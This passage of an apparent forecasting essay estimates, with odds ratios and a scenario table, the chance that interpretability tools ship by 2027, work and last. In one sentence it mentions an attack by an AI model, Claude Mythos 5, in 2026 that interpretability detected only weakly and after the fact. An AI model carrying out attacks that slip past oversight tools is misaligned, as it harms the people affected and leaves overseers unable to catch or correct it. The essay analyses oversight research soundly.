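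0.31 × 0.4 × 1.4 × 1.5 ≈ 0.26

which is a 21 per cent chance of shipping on time (0.26 ÷ 1.26).

The starting estimate for "worked" is 67 per cent, or odds of 2 to 1. In 2026 interpretability gave only a weak hint about Claude Mythos 5's attack, after it had happened. A likelihood ratio of 0.5 for that evidence lowers the estimate to 50 per cent.

The best starting point for estimating "lasted" is the seven fixes that worked. Six have a clear verdict, and four of those lasted, which gives an estimate of 62.5 per cent, or odds of 1.67. Developers replace their models every few months, and a tool built for one design may not suit the next. Multiplying the odds by 0.6 to account for this reduces the chance to 50 per cent. The chance of passing all three tests is then 0.21 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 5 per cent.

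Other forecasters could reasonably choose different ratios:

| Input or result | Doubtful | Middle | Hopeful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio for long lead time | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Ratio for control of the product | 1 | 1.4 | 3 |
| Ratio for AI's effect on research | 0.8 | 1.5 | 2 |
| **Chance of shipping on time** | **7%** | **21%** | **57%** |
| Ratio for the 2026 evidence | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| **Chance of working, if shipped** | **33%** | **50%** | **67%** |
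| Ratio for rapid changes in models and tools | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| **Chance of lasting, if it worked** | **33%** | **50%** | **67%** |
| **Chance of passing all three tests** | **1%** | **5%** | **25%** |

The doubtful forecaster uses 0.8 for AI's effect on research because faster progress also produces models that are harder to examine. The hopeful answer is about 30 times the doubtful one, although both forecasters start from the same record. The choice of class matters less here. Starting the middle column from 50 per cent, the highest estimate among the five classes, would raise its final answer from 5 to 11 per cent.

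The multiplication also assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent, which is not entirely true because Meta's two encryption promises influenced the ratios for both lead time and control. Requiring three successes in a row also lowers the answer. Even if each step had an 80 per cent chance of success, all three would succeed only about half the time.

The deadline makes a large difference. Thirteen of the 19 technical fixes eventually arrived, which gives an estimate of 67 per cent for delivery at any time. Using that instead of 24 per cent, with the other middle inputs unchanged, raises the final answer from 5 to 16 per cent. Amodei himself bet more strongly on 2030 to 2035 than on 2027. The 5 per cent figure therefore applies to someone who needs the tool before a powerful model appears in 2027, but it is too low for someone asking whether interpretability will ever do the job.
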